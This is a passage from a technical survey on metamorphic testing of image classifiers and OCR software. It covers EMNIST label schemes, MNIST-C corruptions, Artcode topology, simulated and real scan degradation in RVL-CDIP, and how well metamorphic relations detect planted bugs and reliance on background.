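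The operation lowered scores only slightly. The nine networks averaged between 93.6% and 97.0% across the severity levels, compared with 95.7% to 97.8% on clean images. These scores use the original labels, so most of the characters must still have contained enough information to identify them.

The program that thickens a stroke can have bugs too. Jameel, Lin and Liu (2015), in *Test oracles based on metamorphic relations for image processing applications*, applied metamorphic testing to the two operations involved, dilation and erosion. One exact relation between them is that thickening white strokes with a symmetrical brush gives the same picture as inverting the image, thinning the white areas with the same brush and inverting it back. This relation is worth checking before blaming a classifier for its output on a strange follow-up image.

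### Upper and lower case in EMNIST

A lower-case c and a capital C have the same shape and differ mainly in size. Whether changing one into the other is harmless depends on the list of labels. For example, Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017), in *EMNIST*, released several versions of one large collection of handwritten characters, with different labels for the same images.

The collection has 814,255 characters from forms gathered by NIST, the US standards institute. The ByClass version has 62 classes: ten digits, 26 capitals and 26 lower-case letters. The ByMerge version combines the two cases of every letter except A, B, D, E, F, G, H, N, Q, R and T, leaving 47 classes. The Letters version drops the digits and combines the two cases of every letter. It has 26 classes according to Western Sydney University's *EMNIST Readme*, although a table in the paper lists 37.

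| Change | ByClass (62) | ByMerge (47) | Letters (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c to C | label changes | same label | same label |
| g to G | label changes | label changes | same label |
| l to I | label changes | label changes | label changes |
| O to 0 | label changes | label changes | 0 is not in the task |

The merged classes don't follow shape exactly. ByMerge puts l and L together, although a plain handwritten l often looks more like a capital I or a 1. Replacing l with L therefore doesn't count as an error, despite the visible foot of the L, but replacing l with I does, even if the two look identical.

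Merging classes raised a simple network's score from 77.57% on ByClass to 80.87% on ByMerge. Cohen and colleagues cite stronger networks from earlier work that reached 88.12% on ByClass and 91.79% on ByMerge, so merging removed about 31% of the errors. Those errors came from confusing the upper and lower case of a letter, which does not matter in a system that ignores case.

Size causes a further difficulty because the conversion program removes it. The program crops each character to its outline and scales it to fill a 28 by 28 pixel frame, apart from a narrow border. If a tester takes a c from the original form, enlarges it by half and runs the conversion, the result is almost the same image as before, so the classifier will almost certainly give the same answer. Under ByClass, the enlarged letter may now be a capital C, so the constant answer may be a case of excessive invariance. Better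 training wouldn't fix this, because the classifier never receives the size. Under ByMerge, c and C share a label, so the answer should stay the same.

Relative size isn't a perfect clue even on the form, since some people write a lower-case c as tall as another person's capital. A tester who wants to check case therefore has to keep the rest of the line in the image.

### Characters that only context can settle

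Some characters, such as O and 0, or l, 1 and I, look the same in many people's handwriting, and a small change can turn one into another. For example, narrowing a round letter O by a fifth may give it the proportions of a zero. This is a near-neighbour change in a task with both letters and digits, but it is harmless in a task with digits only, because there is no class for the letter O.

Cohen and colleagues found that confusions among l, 1 and I accounted for a significant share of the errors when digits were included. In the letters-only version, I and L were still the pair most often confused, followed by G and Q, whose lower-case forms are similar. The network recognised only 65.5% of the Gs but 95.8% of the Os, which could not be mistaken for zeros in this version.

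If two people write identical circles, one in the word "ROAD" and one in the number "100", the correct labels are O and 0. No classifier that sees only the circle can get both right, so the function h, which gives the correct label, needs the surrounding text as well as the character. Rereading the cropped images won't settle the label, because a labeller who sees only the circle has to guess.

A tester can merge such characters or leave them out. If the system reads whole lines, the tester can also check whether it uses the context by pasting the same circle into a name and into a sum of money. The system should read O in the name and 0 in the sum, and it fails if it gives the same answer for both.

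### How MNIST-C chose its corruptions

*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) selects distortions for the MNIST test digits from 31 candidates in earlier work on robustness and image processing. For each candidate, Mu and Gilmer looked for a strength that made classifiers less accurate while people could still read the digit. They kept 15, choosing corruptions that caused errors in various models, preserved the digit's meaning, were plausible in real use, and added something that the other corruptions did not.

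They checked the second criterion by inspecting the images, and judged most of a simple network's errors to be on digits that are easy to read. A fair number of errors could still be on doubtful digits, so a tester who borrows these settings should still look at some of the violations.

The simple network had an error rate of 0.78% on clean digits. Its error rates on the 15 corruptions were as follows.

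| Error rate | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| below 3% | shot noise 1.7%, dotted line 1.9%, spatter 2.2%, shear 2.3%, brightness 2.7% |
| 4% to 9% | scale 4.0%, impulse noise 4.8%, glass blur 6.0%, rotation 6.3%, motion blur 6.3%, zigzag line 8.2%, fog 8.3%, inverted stripe 8.5% |
| above 30% | edges only 32.8%, shift 43.7% |

The average error rate across the 15 corruptions is 9.3%. (The paper's overall error rate of 8.8%, or 91.21% accuracy, also includes the clean images.) Two of the corruptions, shifting the digit and replacing it with its outline, caused more than half of all the errors, so the average mostly reflects those two.

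These figures also bound the violation rate that a metamorphic test would have found. With shifted digits, at most 0.78% of the pairs could have had a wrong prediction on both images, so between 42.9% and 44.5% of the pairs must have been violations.

Mu and Gilmer chose corruptions and strengths that cause errors, so the average overstates how often the network would fail on everyday digits. Under their fourth criterion, they also left out corruptions that overlapped with others. The absence of JPEG compression, which was a candidate, therefore doesn't mean that it is rare or that it changes labels.

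Training on a corruption removes most of its value as a test. After further training on shifted digits, the network classified 99.07% of them correctly. Training on all the corruptions except the one being tested helped much less. Across the 31 corruptions, average accuracy on the omitted corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%, and accuracy on digits with an inverted stripe fell from 91.47% to 75.36%.

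The error rates are for 2019 networks, but researchers still use the dataset. *Domain Adaptation via Feature Refinement* (2025) uses it to test a method for adapting a classifier to new conditions. *Encoding Robust Topological Signatures for Hyperdimensional Computing* (2026) compares a conventional network with a classifier that uses explicit information about shape. The conventional network scored 99.1% on clean MNIST digits. The shape-based classifier was less accurate on clean digits but more robust to several corruptions.

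Papers use "MNIST-C" for different sets of images, so their scores may not be comparable. *RECAP* (2026) applies the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, including snow and frost, to MNIST at five strengths and calls the result MNIST-C. Mu and Gilmer's MNIST-C uses one strength per corruption and leaves out snow and frost, which they had considered including.

In the Tamil benchmark, two current networks with similar accuracy on clean characters differed greatly under noise. On clean characters, ConvNeXt scored 97.82% and MnasNet, a small network, scored 97.11%. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30 brightness levels out of 255, ConvNeXt scored 97.81%, while MnasNet scored 0.66%, about what guessing among 156 classes would give.

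ConvNeXt recovered the original label from nearly all the noisy images, so the noise had not destroyed the evidence for that label, and MnasNet's failures are almost certainly mistakes. The results for Gaussian blur are harder to interpret. No network averaged more than 58.5%, and the strongest setting had a radius of five pixels in a 64-pixel image. Some of those characters may be unreadable to people too, and we can't tell from the scores how many.

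### Artcodes and a formal definition of the class

Nobody has an exact definition of a handwritten 3, so people have to judge the effect of a change by eye. Artcodes, which are decorative drawings that a phone can scan like a barcode, do have an exact definition. It uses only topology, meaning which parts of the drawing touch or enclose which others.

An Artcode has a closed outline divided into regions, usually five. Each region contains one or more blobs, which are solid marks that don't touch the region's edge. The scanner counts the blobs in each region and sorts the counts, so a drawing of penguins might have the code 1-1-2-3-5. Designers may draw anything around the outline that doesn't disturb this structure.

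A tester can use this definition to predict the effect of many changes. Turning, mirroring or bending the drawing leaves every blob in its region, and since the scanner sorts the counts, the code stays the same. Thickening the lines until a blob touches the edge removes that blob from the count. If it was the only blob in its region, the region no longer meets the definition.

A speck of dirt inside a region has the opposite effect, because it counts as a new blob unless the software ignores very small marks. The code 1-1-2-3-5 might become 1-1-2-3-6. As with the EMNIST letters, whether the change is harmless or causes an error depends on the labelling scheme. The correct label stays the same if the task is only to say whether an image contains an Artcode, but it changes if the task is to read the code.

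Cutting an Artcode into pieces is less predictable. A cut through the outline breaks the definition, but many designs repeat the structure several times, so a piece may contain a complete smaller Artcode. Xu, Towey and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing Supervised Classifications with Metamorphic Relations*, based two relations on this. Separation divides an image into four equal blocks and runs the classifier on each. The four probabilities of "Artcode" should add up to at least as much for an Artcode as for another image:

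Σ Pr(block i of an Artcode) ≥ Σ Pr(block i of a non-Artcode).

Occlusion uses the same comparison with four larger, overlapping blocks. Each larger block should also look at least as much like an Artcode as the smaller blocks do, because it is more likely to contain a whole structure.

Both relations compare images from two known classes, so the tester needs labelled source images. Both are also heuristic, since an Artcode may have no repeated parts. Xu, Towey and colleagues (2021) therefore compared groups of images in *Using Metamorphic Relations to Verify and Enhance Artcode Classification*. They had 47 Artcodes and 116 other images, chosen to look similar. For each image, they combined the predictions for its eight blocks into one score. They then compared the Artcodes' scores with those of each of 20 random groups of 47 drawn from the other images.

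The Artcodes had a higher average than each of the 20 groups. Of the 20 differences, 10 were statistically significant in an analysis of variance, 13 in a test based on ranks, and 16 or 17 in a test designed for multiple comparisons (the text and the table differ by one). Xu and colleagues conclude that the classifier did not violate either relation.

The 20 comparisons provide less evidence than 20 independent ones would, because every group came from the same 116 images and the groups overlap heavily. The classifier satisfied the relations even though, by the paper's estimate, it recognised only 30% to 40% of the Artcodes.

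They also used the block scores to correct the classifier's answers. A high score changed the answer to "Artcode" and a low one changed it to "non-Artcode". In one setting, a score in between left the answer unchanged. With a random-forest classifier, this corrected the answers for an average of 13.3 Artcodes and made 1.9 right answers wrong. Among the other images, it corrected 7.3 and made 15.6 wrong. The net gain was about three images out of 163, or seven with a different type of classifier. The non-Artcodes it made wrong tended to have connected regions and repeated patterns, so their pieces looked like pieces of an Artcode even though the whole drawing did not meet the definition.

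## Scanned document images

Given a scanned page, a document classifier returns the page's type, such as invoice, letter or form, while optical character recognition (OCR) software returns its text. A distortion can change the correct text without changing the correct type.

Suppose an invoice ends with "Total 1,480.00" and a drop of coffee covers the 4. The page still has a seller's name, a table of items and a total, so people would still call it an invoice, and the classifier should still classify it as one. But the total could be any of ten amounts, from 1,080.00 to 1,980.00. If the OCR software still returns 1,480.00, it has supplied a digit that nobody can read.

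Whether that is a mistake depends on the labelling rules. If the invoice lists three items at 900.00, 300.00 and 280.00, a bookkeeper can add them up and enter 1,480.00, but a clerk told to copy only what is legible should mark the digit as missing. A smaller stain can do more harm, because a speck in the middle of "1480" may look like a decimal point. The amount then reads as 14.80, which is valid, so nothing seems to be missing.

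The tester can still use a stained page to test OCR software by restricting the relation to the text outside the stain. The program that added the stain has its coordinates, so it can skip the words underneath and compare the rest. If the software reads different prices for an unstained item on the original and stained pages, at least one reading is wrong.

Testers often compare texts by character accuracy, which is (n − E)/n. Here n is the number of characters in the correct text, and E is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. In *Computer Vision Intelligence Test Modeling and Generation*, Shu, Miu and colleagues (2024) used this measure to test two phone apps on shopping receipts. They changed one condition at a time, such as lighting or distance, to tell which one caused a failure. Accuracy was up to 96.7% in normal conditions.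 In difficult conditions, it fell to 88.5% for one app and 82.5% for the other.

A test passed if at least 95% of the characters were correct. A page of 2,000 characters could therefore pass with 100 of them wrong, and one wrong digit in an invoice total would lower the page's accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. For invoices, it's better to compare the amounts separately and require them to match exactly.

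### How pages degrade

The table shows what moderate damage usually does to a page.

| Distortion | Usual cause | Document type | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skew | crooked page on the glass | same | lines slope, so a price may end up level with the wrong item |
| Bleed-through | ink from the back of the page | same | mirrored strokes cross the letters |
| Faded ink | age or an empty cartridge | same while headings and tables are visible | thin strokes disappear first |
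| Stains | coffee, damp, a dirty copier | same unless they cover a decisive heading | covered words are lost |
| Folds | posting or filing | same | words along the crease are distorted |
| Fax lines | dirty or faulty parts | same | streaks join or cross out characters |
| Low resolution | fax machines, small image files | same | small print is lost first |

Skew matters more on a page than on a single character. A one-degree rotation is unnoticeable in an isolated digit, but on an A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch, which is 2,480 pixels wide, it shifts a line of text vertically by 43 pixels from one edge to the other. Lines of ordinary 10-point text are about 50 pixels apart, so software that reads straight across could pair an item with the price on an adjacent line. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, measured a median skew of 0.44 degrees in Tobacco3482, a set of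 old office scans, which gives the tester a realistic starting strength.

Resolution also affects the two tasks differently. A 10-point digit is about 29 pixels high at 300 dots per inch and 10 at 100. Many image classifiers first shrink the whole page to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves the digit less than two pixels high. A stain on that digit then barely changes the classifier's input, so passing the test shows very little.

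### Simulating the damage

A degradation model is a program that imitates what happens to a page between printing and scanning. *Augraphy* (Groleau, Chee and colleagues, 2022) presents one with 26 effects in three phases. The ink phase alters only the print, for example with bleed-through or the streaks of an empty cartridge. The paper phase prepares a background from photographs of real paper and adds texture, stains or a watermark. The program then copies the text from the clean page onto this background. The post phase imitates later events, such as folding, faxing and dirty photocopying.

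Separating the phases makes the damage more realistic. A program that fades the finished image lightens the paper's stains along with the ink, but on a real page the ink can fade while the stains stay as dark as before.

A simple formula for bleed-through is

x′(u, v) = x(u, v) · (1 − β(1 − y(w − u, v))),

where x is the brightness of the front of the page, y that of the back, w the width, and β the share of the ink that shows through. Using w − u mirrors the back. At β = 0.3, black ink on the back darkens blank paper on the front from 1 to 0.7. A pencil mark on the front with brightness 0.8 is then lighter than the ink from the back. Software that turns every pixel below 0.75 black and the rest white will keep the unwanted text and delete the pencil.

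Augraphy applies each effect with a probability the user sets, and returns every intermediate image along with the settings. If a prediction changes, the tester can run the classifier on the intermediate images to find the step where it changed. An older program, DocCreator, concentrates on the damage in historical documents. It can also wrap a page around a curved surface, which Augraphy could not do in 2022.

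Groleau and colleagues tested Tesseract, a free OCR program, on 15 clean pages and noisy versions of them. They used Tesseract's reading of each clean page as the reference, so this was in effect a metamorphic test, and a word that Tesseract misread the same way both times counted as correct. The noisy readings were 52% less accurate on average and 84% less accurate in the worst case. They describe the noisy pages as readable to people, but a drop that large is reason for a tester to look at some of the pages before blaming the software.

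### Scanning the same page twice

A tester can also make a pair of images without simulation by scanning a printed page, lifting it off the glass and scanning it again. Both scans show the same sheet, so the correct document type and text are the same, provided that both are legible. The images differ in the ways, and by the amounts, that real scans do. But scanning takes time, and the pairs cover only the scanners the tester has.

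Eskenazi, Gomez-Krämer and Ogier (2017), in *A study of the factors influencing OCR stability for hybrid security*, wanted to detect forged documents by comparing the text of an alleged copy with that of the original. This works only if OCR software returns the same text for every honest copy. They set 22 pages, including invoices and payslips, in every combination of six fonts, three sizes and four styles, which made 1,584 documents. They printed each on three printers and scanned each printout nine times, which produced 42,768 images.

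They call a program f stable if

s₂(f(a), f(b)) = s₁(a, b) for all images a and b.

Here s₁ is 1 if the two images are copies of the same document and 0 otherwise, and s₂ is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. As usual, copies must give matching outputs. But different documents must also give different outputs, so a program that returned blank text for every page would fail.

The table shows how often two copies gave different texts. In the "merged" rows, the researchers treated look-alike characters such as O and 0 as the same and ignored spaces and empty lines.

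| Program | 150 dots per inch | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 89% | 87% | 85% |
| Tesseract, merged | 88% | 70% | 65% |
| FineReader | 76% | 70% | 68% |
| FineReader, merged | 62% | 50% | 48% |

The best result was 31%, while the researchers were aiming for less than 5%. FineReader, a commercial program, achieved it with merged characters and only favourable pages. These pages had no italics, small print, program code, Times or Courier, and had a resolution of at least 300 dots per inch.

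The pages were clean, and at 300 dots per inch FineReader misread only 1.1% of the characters, or 22 on a page of about 2,000. If these errors fell at random, two copies would almost never agree, yet 30% did. The errors must therefore have been concentrated on certain pages or have recurred in the same places. Eskenazi and colleagues found signs that they recurred. At 600 dots per inch the error rate was almost the same, but more copies agreed, so the programs were repeating their mistakes more consistently, and some of the pairs that agreed contained the same errors.

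The programs are almost ten years old. Comparing whole pages is also very strict, since a difference of one comma counts as a violation. The result doesn't measure how often two scans of an invoice would give different totals.

Large archives contain repeated scans by accident. RVL-CDIP, the standard collection for testing document classifiers, has 400,000 pages that American tobacco companies had to release in lawsuits, sorted into 16 types. Larson, Lim and Leach (2023) noticed in *On Evaluation of Document Classification with RVL-CDIP* that many of its documents seem to have been scanned more than once.

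Larson and Leach later wrote a program to find such pairs. It describes each page with 512 numbers and picks the ten most similar pages as candidates. It keeps a candidate if at least 100 local details match and the two texts are similar enough. On 1,472 pairs they had judged by hand, every pair it kept was genuine, and it found 83% of the genuine pairs. About 35% of the test pages had a match in the training set.

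Some of these matches are the same form filled in twice with different details. The two pages have the same correct document type but different text, so the pair can test a classifier but not OCR software. The tester should also choose pairs from outside the training data, because a classifier may give the right answer for a page it was trained on and fail on similar ones.

### Document classifiers under distortion

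*Are Deep Models Robust against Real Distortions?* (Saifullah, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2022) tests eight image-only networks on document pages altered by 21 distortions, each at five strengths. The pages come from Tobacco3482 and the 40,000-page test set of RVL-CDIP, which alone yields 4.2 million distorted pages. The paper reports each network's errors as a percentage of those of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The table shows some of these percentages converted back to error rates on RVL-CDIP, averaged over the five strengths.

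| Distortion | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12% | 10% | 7% |
| JPEG compression | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| curled paper | 12% | 10% | 7% |
| ink blotches | 23% | 15% | 9% |
| contrast | 37% | 38% | 12% |
| fibrous paper noise | 29% | 52% | 18% |
| multiscale paper noise | 45% | 72% | 29% |

ResNet-50 was more accurate than AlexNet on clean pages but much worse on pages with simulated paper texture. Under fibrous noise its error rate rose by 42 percentage points, so its prediction must have changed on at least 42% of the pairs of clean and noisy pages. EfficientNet-B4 still classified 82% of the noisy pages correctly, so the document type was still recognisable on most of them, and most of ResNet-50's failures were real mistakes. This is less certain for multiscale noise, since even the best network in the table failed on 29% of pages.

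Saifullah and colleagues say that accuracy fell from about 90% to as low as about 40%, but their error table implies a lower figure, about 28% for ResNet-50 under multiscale noise.

They left out classifiers that also use the page's text, but suspected that distortions would harm them by causing OCR errors. Larson and Leach's 2026 audit shows how much such classifiers depend on the OCR software, even when the image stays the same. LayoutLMv2, which combines image, text and layout, reached 88.7% accuracy when they ran it on text from Tesseract, while its developers had reported 95.3% with Microsoft's OCR software. These figures come from separate runs, but in tests with the same type of classifier, changing only the OCR software changed accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 percentage points.

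On about 21,000 of the 400,000 pages, one of the two OCR programs returned some text and the other returned none. A tester can use this difference as a metamorphic test by giving the classifier the same page twice, each time with the text from a different program. The page itself is the same, so nobody has to judge whether its type has changed.

Erasing an irrelevant mark can also expose a fault. During the lawsuits, the parties stamped identification codes on about 92% of the RVL-CDIP pages. The codes have no bearing on whether a page is a letter or an invoice, but pages with neighbouring numbers are often of the same type. A program given only features of the codes identified the right type for 69% of the pages. Larson and Leach show a page that an image classifier labelled correctly until they erased its code, and report that a leading model's accuracy fell by 11 percentage points without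 the codes.

On 1,002 newer documents, most of which had never been on paper, classifiers that use only the image lost 14 to 28 percentage points (16 to 28 in the paper's summary), while those that use the text lost 3 to 4. The newer documents also differ in layout and subject, so the missing scanner noise may explain only part of the loss. Still, a tester whose classifier learned from old scans should try removing noise as well as adding it.

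### When the type is unclear before any change

RVL-CDIP's creators never published definitions of its 16 document types, so Larson and colleagues wrote their own and checked a sample of 16,000 pages. They estimated that 8.1% had a wrong label or fitted none of the types, and that another 1.7% had more than one valid label. In one case, two nearly identical pages had different labels, "news article" and "letter".

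For the later audit, seven students spent about two years checking all 400,000 pages. Larson and Leach put the error rate at 10.5%, with 5.2% of pages fitting none of the types, 3.8% belonging to another type, and 1.5% fitting two or more. The rate was 1.5% for résumés, 15% for invoices and 31% for letters. Among the pages that received a new label, 84% of the letters became memos and 87% of the invoices became budgets.

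Wrong labels don't directly affect a metamorphic test, but pages with two correct types can cause false alarms. Suppose a page is both a form and a questionnaire, and the classifier's answer changes from one to the other after a slight blur that preserves everything on the page. The test counts this as a violation, although both answers are right. Treating a violation as proof of a mistake assumes that each source image has exactly one correct label.

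By contrast, a page that fits none of the listed types can pass a noise test every time, although no answer is correct. RVL-CDIP contains many copies of a placeholder page for documents whose images were not available online, and most of these copies are labelled as advertisements. All 45 classifiers that the researchers trained on the original labels classified every copy in the test set as an advertisement.

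About 6.7% of the pages have either no correct type or several. They probably produce a disproportionate share of the violations, since a small change can be enough to alter the prediction for a page between two types. If predictions changed on 10% of these pages and 1% of the rest, these pages would account for about 42% of all violations. It therefore helps to leave them out of the source images, or at least to write down which type takes priority. In RVL-CDIP, for example, a handwritten letter counts as "handwritten".

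### Near-neighbour changes to a document

A near neighbour of a document differs from it in a feature that helps to identify its type. If a tester removes the letterhead from a page that begins "Dear Ms Khan" and ends with a signature, people will still call it a letter. If the page has no greeting, the letterhead may be all that distinguishes it from a memo. The tester can treat removing the letterhead as output-preserving for letters with a greeting and as a near-neighbour change for letters without one.

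Replacing the title "Invoice" with "Quotation" changes the label only if the labelling scheme separates the two. Under Larson and Leach's definitions, quotations belong to "budget", so the correct label should change to "budget". But the page may still have an invoice number, a due date and bank details, and some people will call it an invoice with the wrong heading. The tester can change these details one at a time, for example by replacing "payment due" with "valid until", and ask people at what point they stop calling the page an invoice.

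If a classifier keeps predicting "invoice", the title may have been unreadable in its input. Capitals in a 24-point title are only four or five pixels high when the page is shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. If the classifier was trained on the original RVL-CDIP labels, its training data also included many budgets labelled as invoices.

Words on a scan have to be changed without leaving visible traces, or the classifier may react to a white rectangle instead of the new text. Larson and Leach developed a program that does this to replace personal data such as birth dates. It compares the old words with 19 fonts and picks the closest, then measures the old words' size, stroke thickness and slope. It covers the old words with paper texture from nearby, redraws any ruled lines, writes the new words and adds wear with Augraphy.

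When details on 445 résumés were replaced in this way, none of an image classifier's predictions changed, so the true rate of changed predictions is probably below 0.7%. Such replacements are output-preserving for document type, since a résumé with another birth date is still a résumé. For OCR, they change the correct output in a known way, so the tester can require the OCR software to return the new date.

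The replaced details covered less than 2% of the area on most pages, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when all the text changes. Suppose a tester keeps an invoice's letterhead, columns and ruled lines but replaces the items and prices with laboratory test results. A person reading the page would call it a report, though from across the room it would still look like an invoice. A classifier that uses only a small image of the page has much the same distant view, and its unchanged answer would be excessive invariance, which adding scanner noise would not expose.

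## What each kind of change can detect

A classifier can fail a metamorphic test for different reasons, and it can pass one despite a serious fault. Its code may contain an error. It may be fragile, so that ordinary noise or blur changes its answer. It may rely on the background instead of the object. Or it may be excessively invariant, so that its answer stays the same when the correct label changes. The table lists a suitable change for each fault, the predictions that would expose the fault, and a test that would miss it.

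| Fault | Change to make | Predictions that expose it | Test that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming error | shuffle the pixels of all training and test images alike, then retrain (for some programs) | any difference beyond rounding | noise on a finished classifier, which can't separate a bug from poor training |
| Fragility | add light noise, blur or a small shift | 3, then 8, while people still read 3 | saving the image in another lossless format |
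| Reliance on background | cover the object, or cover everything else | "mouse" with no mouse left, or another label when only the mouse is left | light noise over the whole image |
| Excessive invariance | close the gaps of a 3 until people read 8 | 3, then 3 | any test that requires equal predictions |

A classifier that always answers 7 passes every equality check. It also passes the half-turn test for digits, because that test skips pairs whose source prediction is not 0, 6, 8 or 9. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use a constant classifier as their extreme case. No change to an image can alter its answer, so it is perfectly robust, but also wrong whenever a change turns a 7 into something else. To catch it, the tester can erase the bar of a 7, confirm that people now read a 1, and see that the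 answer is still 7.

### Programming errors

Exact relations are the best way to find programming errors, because poor training data can't cause a violation. Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, worked out relations for two programs, some exact and some approximate, and checked whether the relations would find bugs planted in the code.

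The first program classifies digits of 8 by 8 pixels with a support vector machine, a learning method that compares a new image with the training images. To separate two classes, it gives an image x the score

D(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b.

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), and training determines the numbers αᵢ and b. The kernel K measures how alike two images are. The program offers two kernels. The linear kernel multiplies the two images pixel by pixel and adds the products. The radial kernel, exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), depends on the distance between the images. Four relations follow from these formulas.

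| Change | Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| shuffle the pixels of all images in the same way and retrain | same labels and scores | both kernels add up over the pixels in any order |
| reorder the training images and retrain | same labels and scores | the training problem is the same |
| add a constant to every pixel of all images and retrain (radial kernel) | same labels and scores | the constant cancels in x − xᵢ |
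| multiply a test image by 2 and by 3 (linear kernel) | scores for x, 2x and 3x are equally spaced | the sum grows in proportion and b stays fixed |

The relation tests the program's arithmetic, so it doesn't matter that the shuffled pixels no longer show a digit. A support vector machine with these kernels never uses information about which pixels are neighbours.

The second program is a residual network, or ResNet, that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. It does use the relationships between neighbouring pixels, so an arbitrary shuffle would ruin it. Dwarakanath and colleagues instead reordered the red, green and blue channels of all images, or rotated and flipped all of them, and retrained the network. Rearranging the network's weights to match would give the same results as before, but training may not find those weights. So they compared the test loss, a measure of how poorly the predictions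 fit the correct labels, across the versions, and counted a bug if its standard deviation went above 9 at any point in training. For correct code, the standard deviation never went above 4.8 in seven combinations of network and dataset.

Two more relations work on a finished network. The program standardises each image by subtracting the mean μ of its pixel values and dividing by their standard deviation σ. If a tester has already standardised the image, or has multiplied it by a positive constant k, the result is the same, since

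(kx − μ(kx)) / σ(kx) = (x − μ(x)) / σ(x).

They planted bugs with a tool that makes one small change to the code at a time, such as replacing a plus with a minus. They threw out changes that crashed the program, had no effect on its output, or only altered settings such as the learning rate. That left six bugs in the first program and 16 of the original 459 in the second.

All six bugs in the support vector machine made it read the labels from the wrong column of the data file. Shuffling the pixels exposed all six, because the program was using a pixel value as the label and the shuffle put a different pixel in that column. In the residual network, the metamorphic relations caught eight of the 16 bugs.

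The reported detection rate is 71%, or 20 bugs out of 28. But this total includes the six support vector machine bugs twice, once for each kernel. Counting them once gives 14 out of 22, or 64%, and those six are all versions of one mistake. The 50% rate for the residual network is a better guide to how well the method detects varied bugs, though it depends slightly on the threshold, since two of the eight bugs detected there exceeded it by only 0.1.

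The relations missed all four bugs that altered the structure of the network. The support vector machine offers a simple example of why. If a programmer doubles γ by mistake, the radial kernel still depends only on the distance between two images. Shuffling the pixels doesn't change that distance, so the faulty program gives the same answers before and after the shuffle, and the bug goes undetected.

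A tester who receives a finished classifier can't retrain it, so they can use only the last two relations, which caught two of the 16 bugs. Retraining is also slow. The residual network experiments took 163 days of computing time, even though they used only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images.

### Why the detection rates differ

A much larger experiment had a much lower detection rate. In *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers*, Saha and Kanewala (2019) planted 709 faults in a nearest-neighbour program, which gives each new item the most common label among its closest training items. They applied 11 relations, such as reordering the input features, duplicating training items and renaming the classes. The relations caught 105 faults, or 14.8%.

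In an earlier study, Xiaoyuan Xie, Murphy and others caught 19 of 24 faults, or 79%, with the same relations and the same classification method. Saha and Kanewala think, plausibly, that the earlier faults came from a narrow choice of code changes and didn't represent the mistakes programmers might make. They also report that the rate fell as they went from 100 faults to 600. The rate depends on which faults are in the sample, and the number of faults can't have caused the fall, because a random sample of 100 has the same expected detection rate as a random sample of 600.

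The selection of faults also explains part of the gap between 14.8% and 71%. Of the 28 bugs in the image classifiers, 12 were of one kind that a single relation always catches. Saha and Kanewala's faults were spread over six files of a general-purpose program. They left out faults they recognised as harmless and kept the others if the tests ran the faulty line. However, a faulty line can run without changing any result in those tests.

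The tests also compared different outputs. Dwarakanath and colleagues compared the support vector machine's scores to within a millionth, so a slight arithmetic error could show up. The nearest-neighbour tests compared labels, which a small error in a distance seldom changes because it seldom alters which items are closest. The data were also random, with four numbers and a random label per item, and the program did not involve images.

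Saha and Kanewala's figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. They took 100 faults from each of two fault-planting tools and report detection rates of 43.6% and 35.1%. If the relations caught about 35 of the 100 faults from the second tool, they could have caught only about 70 of the 609 from the first, which is 11%, not 43.6%. The percentages may be averages of some kind, or one of them may be wrong. A tester can't use either 71% or 14.8% to estimate how likely an exact relation is to find the next bug in an image classifier.

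### Fragility under ordinary distortion

Output-preserving noise is the natural test for fragility. In the Tamil character benchmark, for example, MnasNet failed under noise that ConvNeXt handled easily.

Exact relations miss this fault, sometimes without the tester noticing. A tester might multiply an image by a constant to check whether the classifier copes with dim light, but in the residual network above, the program cancels the constant before the network receives the image. Apart from the effects of rounding and clipping, the classifier would pass at every brightness, even if a little grain made it useless. Testers should therefore find out how the program prepares its images before counting a brightness test as evidence of robustness.

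Current models can still be fragile. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. One of them, Qwen3-VL-2B, changed some of its answers to multiple-choice questions about some 14,000 images after the images were altered in natural ways that kept their meaning. It was right on only 61.7% of the unaltered images, so the share of answers that changed has to be interpreted together with the accuracy. The paper also examines what changes inside the model when the answer stays the same, which comparing answers can't detect.

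### Reliance on the background

Light noise over a whole photograph leaves both the object and its surroundings recognisable, so a classifier that identifies a computer mouse by the keyboard beside it will probably pass the test. To detect that reliance on the background, the tester has to alter the object and the background separately.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?*, made both changes by painting over part of the image with a plain colour. For the object-removing change, they covered the object. The classifier should then give a different label, or the same label with less certainty, measured as the gap between its two highest probabilities. For the object-preserving change, they covered everything except the object, and the label should stay the same.

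They made each change in black, grey and white and counted a violation if at least two of the three versions broke the relation. They located the objects using the datasets' own markings, which are rectangles in ImageNet and exact outlines in COCO, a collection of photographs that usually show several kinds of object. They tested only images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

| | Object covered | Only the object kept |
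|---|---|---|
| Violations, 18 ImageNet classifiers | 0.63% to 2.00% | 8.79% to 18.83% |
| Violations, 3 COCO classifiers | 4.71% to 5.49% | 24.38% to 34.91% |
| Confirmed in a sample, ImageNet | 64.1% | 96.4% |
| Confirmed in a sample, COCO | 78.2% | 86.5% |

(The running text has 9.79% as the lowest rate for ImageNet when only the object was kept, but the counts give 8.79%.)

In one case, a plain rectangle completely covered a bird and the network ResNet-101 still classified the image as "goldfinch". When only the objects are kept, a COCO classifier has to return the same full set of labels as before, such as "person", "motorcycle" and "airplane". A change to any one label counts as a violation, which probably partly explains why the COCO rates in the second column are higher.

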